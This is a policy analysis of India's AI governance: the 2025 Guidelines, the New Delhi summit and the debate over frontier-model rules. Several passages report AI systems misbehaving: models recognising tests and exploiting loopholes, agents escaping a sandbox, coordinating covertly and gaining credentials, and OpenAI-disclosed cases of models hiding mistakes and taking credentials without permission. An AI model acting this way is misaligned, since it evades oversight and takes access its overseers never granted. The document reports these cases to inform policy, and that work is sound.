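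Bengio and colleagues give loss of control its own section and class it as a risk from malfunctions. They found that models can recognise tests and have become more likely to exploit loopholes in them. Bengio, who chaired the report, said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. These signs support the warning about tests in the RAND report that the drafting committee cited, though they do not prove that a model will escape control.

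The international report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The drafting committee leaned towards waiting when it asked for a risk framework based on evidence of harm.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Ravindran chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

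The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the participants recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They also welcomed a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration does not mention frontier models, loss of control or the earlier summits, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it.

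The declaration attracted far more support than its predecessors. An Indian government copy lists 89 countries and international organisations, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number at 91. Broad agreement was easier to reach because the declaration required very little of anyone, with nearly every initiative explicitly voluntary.

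Companies made separate pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed them, as did the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes the first pledge as a promise to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to improve how companies evaluate models across languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* adds that the companies are to publish their findings on usage by the next summit. Despite the name "Frontier AI", neither pledge deals with dangerous capabilities.

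The language pledge could still help with frontier safety. A model that refuses to explain in English how to make a toxin might do so in Tamil. Companies that test their safeguards in both languages could find such failures before an attacker does. But the pledge, as publicly described, doesn't require companies to run these tests or to hold back a model that fails them.

The New Delhi summit was therefore closer to Paris than to Bletchley, and on risk it was further from Bletchley than Paris had been. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) said India had "widened the lens" to development and practical uses. Yet in the same month Vaishnaw, whose ministry had published the Guidelines, wrote approvingly of "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments in the foreword to the international report. If-then commitments follow the same idea as the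 Seoul thresholds, that a developer must take an agreed precaution if its model reaches a certain capability. Neither the Guidelines nor the summit declaration contains such a commitment.

### Retreat or correction?

This history can look like a retreat. In May 2024 an Indian minister joined a statement about frameworks for frontier models, and eighteen months later a government committee published a framework that did not mention them. India then hosted a summit whose declaration also left out the subject.

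The charge needs some qualification, because the Seoul statement was not binding and the Guidelines are a committee's recommendations, not a government decision to abandon it. The United States and the United Kingdom also changed course, endorsing the New Delhi declaration after having joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts. But India was not simply following other governments, since it co-hosted the Paris summit and hosted the one in New Delhi.

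India's defenders can reply that it corrected an agenda written largely by countries that build frontier models. The leaders who agreed the testing statement at Bletchley and the declaration in Seoul came almost entirely from rich countries, and their priorities reflected this. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government in a country with low adoption has good reason to put access first. The correction also led to the New Delhi pledge on multilingual evaluation, which *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the first of its kind.

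This explains what India added to the agenda better than it explains what India left out. A company can test a model in Hindi and also test whether it helps with biological weapons. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, so concern about frontier risk extended beyond the countries where the largest developers are based. A country that imports its most powerful models arguably needs thresholds more, because it has less influence over how companies build those models.

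A better defence would be that the countries hosting frontier developers should test the models while India concentrates on how people use them. The Seoul statement partly supports this, because the ministers spoke of promoting outside evaluation only for models "developed in our jurisdictions". But the frameworks for managing risk were to cover any frontier model available in their countries. India accepted a role in managing those risks in Seoul, and the Guidelines do not fulfil it.

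## Whether India needs rules for frontier models

The published comments on the draft contain few requests for rules on frontier models. Most critics who wanted binding duties pointed to harms that Indians already suffer. More calls for frontier rules appeared in the Indian press in the second half of 2026, after AI agents broke out of their test environments.

### What commenters asked for

Few, if any, AI safety research groups seem to have published their comments, though some may have written to MeitY privately. One of the most specific Indian proposals came later, from Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured and a specialist in AI safety and testing. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Padmanabhuni called for an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. Frontier and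 high-risk AI would face binding rules, while lower-risk uses would stay under voluntary standards.

In August, the Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) described frontier AI as a systemic risk and called for stronger evaluation and oversight. A month later, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to help shape AI safety worldwide, partly through legislation.

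Rights groups had asked for binding duties much earlier, but for other reasons. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, broadly supported the draft. In its *Feedback on the AI Governance Guidelines Development Report*, it asked MeitY to make the transparency commitments mandatory, including for government, and to give outside researchers a way to report errors. It did not ask for assessment before deployment, which the Centre for Internet & Society favoured.

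The final Guidelines drew sharper criticism. In *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, Malhotra (2025) described a 19-year-old student in Faridabad who died by suicide after alleged blackmail with deepfake images, and a 14-year-old in New Delhi whose anxiety attack ChatGPT reportedly mistook for a gastric infection. Malhotra distrusted self-regulation, citing corruption at the former Medical Council of India, and wanted mandatory incident reporting, independent audits and a clear route to redress. Malhotra also wanted the Guidelines' list of risks to include job losses, environmental damage and psychological harm, but did not suggest adding weapons misuse.

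Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, found the guidelines light on accountability and thought they made specific proposals only on deepfakes. The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* objected that the guidelines place no enforceable duties on the state when it uses AI for high-risk purposes, such as in welfare and policing.

Some of these demands would help with frontier models too, though a law on labelling deepfakes would not. An auditor with legal access to a developer's records could check for dangerous capabilities as well as bias, and mandatory reporting could cover an agent that evaded its instructions.

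Industry came closer to the subject than the rights groups did. DSCI suggested that generative, narrow and agentic AI might need different levels of governance, depending on their capabilities and risks. It also wanted the government to give developers incentives to carry out comprehensive safety evaluations before deployment, which would leave the evaluations voluntary. DSCI wanted the incident database to separate AI incidents, which it associated with bias, discrimination and misinformation, from cybersecurity incidents. This could leave a gap, because an AI agent that broke into a company's network without being told to would belong in both groups.

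The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech in the United States, doubted that AI needed its own rules. Its researchers called AI a marketing term and saw the technology as an extension of networked computing. They argued that companies could settle many liability questions by contract, and that sex discrimination is illegal in India whether or not software is involved. But they accepted more state intervention for uses where a product could do more damage, and suggested that AI for medical diagnosis might face the same kind of review as prescription drugs.

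By that test, some frontier models would qualify for strict rules, like those that require drug companies to test a medicine before they sell it. Contracts would not help much, because most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would never have dealt with the developer.

### Can policy wait for recorded harm?

For rare disasters, arithmetic supports the Centre for Internet & Society's objection that an incident database works after the fact. Suppose an AI-enabled attack has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year, yet there is a 95% chance that the database will contain no such attack after ten years. An official who waited for an entry before acting would probably conclude there was nothing to prevent.

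The committee's defenders can reply that the numbers are invented. Anyone can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, which is a good reason to ask for evidence first. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) gives this reply some support, because it found only "weak plausibility" for most components of loss of control. But it also argued that better measurement would reduce the risk of both overreaction and inaction, which is a reason to test models now, even if it is too early to restrict them.

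The Centre for Internet & Society proposed that the government start the database with risks that academics, civil society and international organisations had already identified, and open it to researchers. Officials would then have a place to record warning signs before anyone was hurt. This partial solution has received little attention in the debate.

Several AI incidents in 2026 were warning signs. According to Business Standard, AI agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and worked together through an outside message board before gaining access to credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The episode resembles the covert coordination that the drafting committee had warned about a year earlier. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, including hiding mistakes, acquiring credentials without permission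 and communicating between environments that were supposed to be isolated. By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in total, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

These cases, none of which was a catastrophe, show that evidence about loss of control can exist before a disaster. Indian officials could read about the cases because OpenAI chose to publish them. The Guidelines would not have required the company to tell India.

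The best evidence for the committee's decision in November 2025 not to recommend a frontier law comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, which is known as misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. If so, the decision had not left India exposed to a high risk of this kind from Anthropic's models by July 2026.

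However, METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's agreement becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. It also covers only one company and doesn't address people deliberately misusing a model.

The critics have the stronger case on testing and reporting, because these would produce the evidence the committee said it wanted. The case for a broad licensing system is weaker, because nobody has shown that Indian officials could tell which models deserve a licence.

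### What a country that imports its models can do

Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". A blanket AI law could therefore burden start-ups and the Indian offices of multinationals without reaching the companies that train the models. Mangalwedhe wanted voluntary rules for models and binding rules for their use in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. This answer would change if an Indian laboratory began training at frontier scale, or if a system in use caused systemic harm, for example to critical infrastructure.

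This is close to the committee's own position and has the same weakness. Under the second condition, stricter rules for infrastructure would come only after harm had occurred.

Padmanabhuni thought binding rules would matter even before India built its own frontier models, but gave reasons that were mostly about bias. Tests would need to reflect Indian languages, accents, caste, religion and economic differences. Such tests would protect Indian users, but they would not reduce the risk of a developer losing control of a model.

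India has some influence over foreign developers through access to its market. In July 2026, MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to justify a new optional username feature and asked it to delay the Indian launch until the ministry finished its consultation. The ministry feared that criminals would exploit the feature, according to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the privacy association IAPP. MeitY relied on rules about safe harbour, which legally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Nadkarni noted in the August column that people were asking whether the government was in effect using safe harbour to approve products before launch.

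An Indian ministry can ask an American company to hold back a messaging feature, and it could ask another to hold back an AI model, but the legal basis would be less certain. When an MP asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries under the Information Technology Act, the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, said it depends on the service and on what the AI system does.

Blocking a model in India would also protect the country only partly, because a criminal abroad could still use it to attack an Indian power grid. Market access works better as a bargaining tool. If a developer runs an extra safety test to keep its Indian customers, that test also covers the model people use in other countries.

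India has less bargaining power when it needs the model itself. *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model for cybersecurity* (IANS, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the government was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses AI to find security flaws. The government wanted access to test critical digital infrastructure. A government that sets strict conditions for developers may have to wait longer for the tools it needs to defend itself.

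India needs less leverage over developers to test a model once it is on sale. Indian researchers can use the public version to check whether its safeguards hold in Hindi or Tamil. But they cannot see unreleased versions, and they will find problems only after the public has access. Testing before release requires the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access.

Liability can reach foreign developers too. The Delhi High Court heard the news agency ANI's copyright case against OpenAI, although it refused ANI interim relief on 24 July. The prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to be careful, but that incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

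The Reserve Bank of India offers the most practical example of what a country that imports frontier models can do. In early June 2026 it ordered banks and other regulated firms to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI by 30 June. Swaminathan Janakiraman, a deputy governor, said the Reserve Bank and other regulators were discussing models in the same class as Anthropic's Mythos. Nadkarni reported that on 24 June the Reserve Bank also published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including those that banks buy from outside suppliers.

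This is good evidence for the committee's view that sectoral regulators can act under existing law. A regulator with expertise in banking responded to frontier AI before there was an AI statute and, apparently, before any disaster. But the order improves the banks' defences without changing the models.

### Regulators' time and staff

One serious argument against frontier rules is that they would take attention away from people AI is already hurting. Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues (2025) argued in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'* that standards from the Global North overlook more pressing needs in the Global South. The Centre for Internet & Society wanted the government to check whether existing regulators had the capacity to deal with AI before it relied on new technical tools.

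Victims of deepfakes still depend heavily on the courts. On 5 August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered social media platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to impropriety. It also asked why people had to go to court over clearly abusive material. Most victims, unlike a minister, cannot hire lawyers. If MeitY has ten officials to spare, they might well help more people this year by running a working complaints system than by forming a frontier model team.

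The trade-off is smaller than it looks, because only a few companies build frontier models. A regulator could deal with all of them without visiting thousands of banks, hospitals and employers. Some of the work also serves both purposes. Specialists who study how models find and exploit software flaws can help prevent ordinary data breaches as well as an attack on the power grid. Nadkarni cites an IBM report that classified 26% of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated.

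Other skills transfer less easily. Someone who can detect caste bias in a lending system may know nothing about toxins. India could leave most biological and chemical testing to foreign safety institutes, provided they share their results, and concentrate on languages and local infrastructure.

A narrow rule would therefore be less burdensome than its opponents fear. MeitY could require developers of the most capable models to give India their dangerous-capability test results and to report serious incidents promptly. The developers would do most of the work, but India would still need a few people to judge whether the results were credible. Mangalwedhe, who opposes binding rules on models, also put independent testing ahead of another set of principles.

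### The government moves towards a law

In December 2025 the government still preferred to rely on existing laws. Its position changed over the following year, starting with the institutions the Guidelines had proposed.

On 13 April 2026, MeitY announced the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), which Vaishnaw chairs. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* describes the group as carrying out the Guidelines' recommendation of an inter-ministerial body. The group's members include the government's principal scientific adviser and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, according to an earlier edition of IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Security officials, who had no seat on the drafting committee, therefore have a role in AI policy. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert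 committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reported that a separate committee of experts from universities, the technology industry and digital policy advises the group.

*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported in late April that the group was set to advocate a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. Such a law could place duties on the developers themselves, which the Guidelines avoided.

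The safety institute's work on frontier models is less clear. A progress report to Parliament in late July listed thirteen "Responsible AI" projects under the wider IndiaAI Mission, in areas such as reducing bias, explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy, detecting deepfakes and assessing risk. Only the risk assessment work seems likely to cover frontier models, and Nadkarni's summary of the report mentions no test for dangerous capabilities. On 1 October the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), although the government says India already has one.

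Ministers began to talk openly about a law in the summer. On 11 June Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed one because AI had changed the world so much since the Information Technology Act of 2000. On 9 July Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation.

India kept to the themes of the New Delhi summit in its diplomacy. When world leaders called for stronger oversight of frontier AI in September, the external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, asked for "human-centric" governance and greater inclusion of the Global South, according to Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion'* (2026).

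On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and called safety "the most important point". According to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he spoke at length about deepfakes, wanted the paper to cover skills as well, and said that industry should take primary responsibility for risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. A paper along these lines could lead to a binding law with no provisions on loss of control. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, and EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that the consultation was still to come.

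The consultation paper missed its deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and did not name the algorithms.

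MeitY may be using the extra time to add frontier models to the paper, or it may only be waiting to see what the new models can do. The encryption findings give it a strong reason to add them, because Indian banks, payment systems and government databases depend on cryptography, and India had no power to require the companies to warn it.
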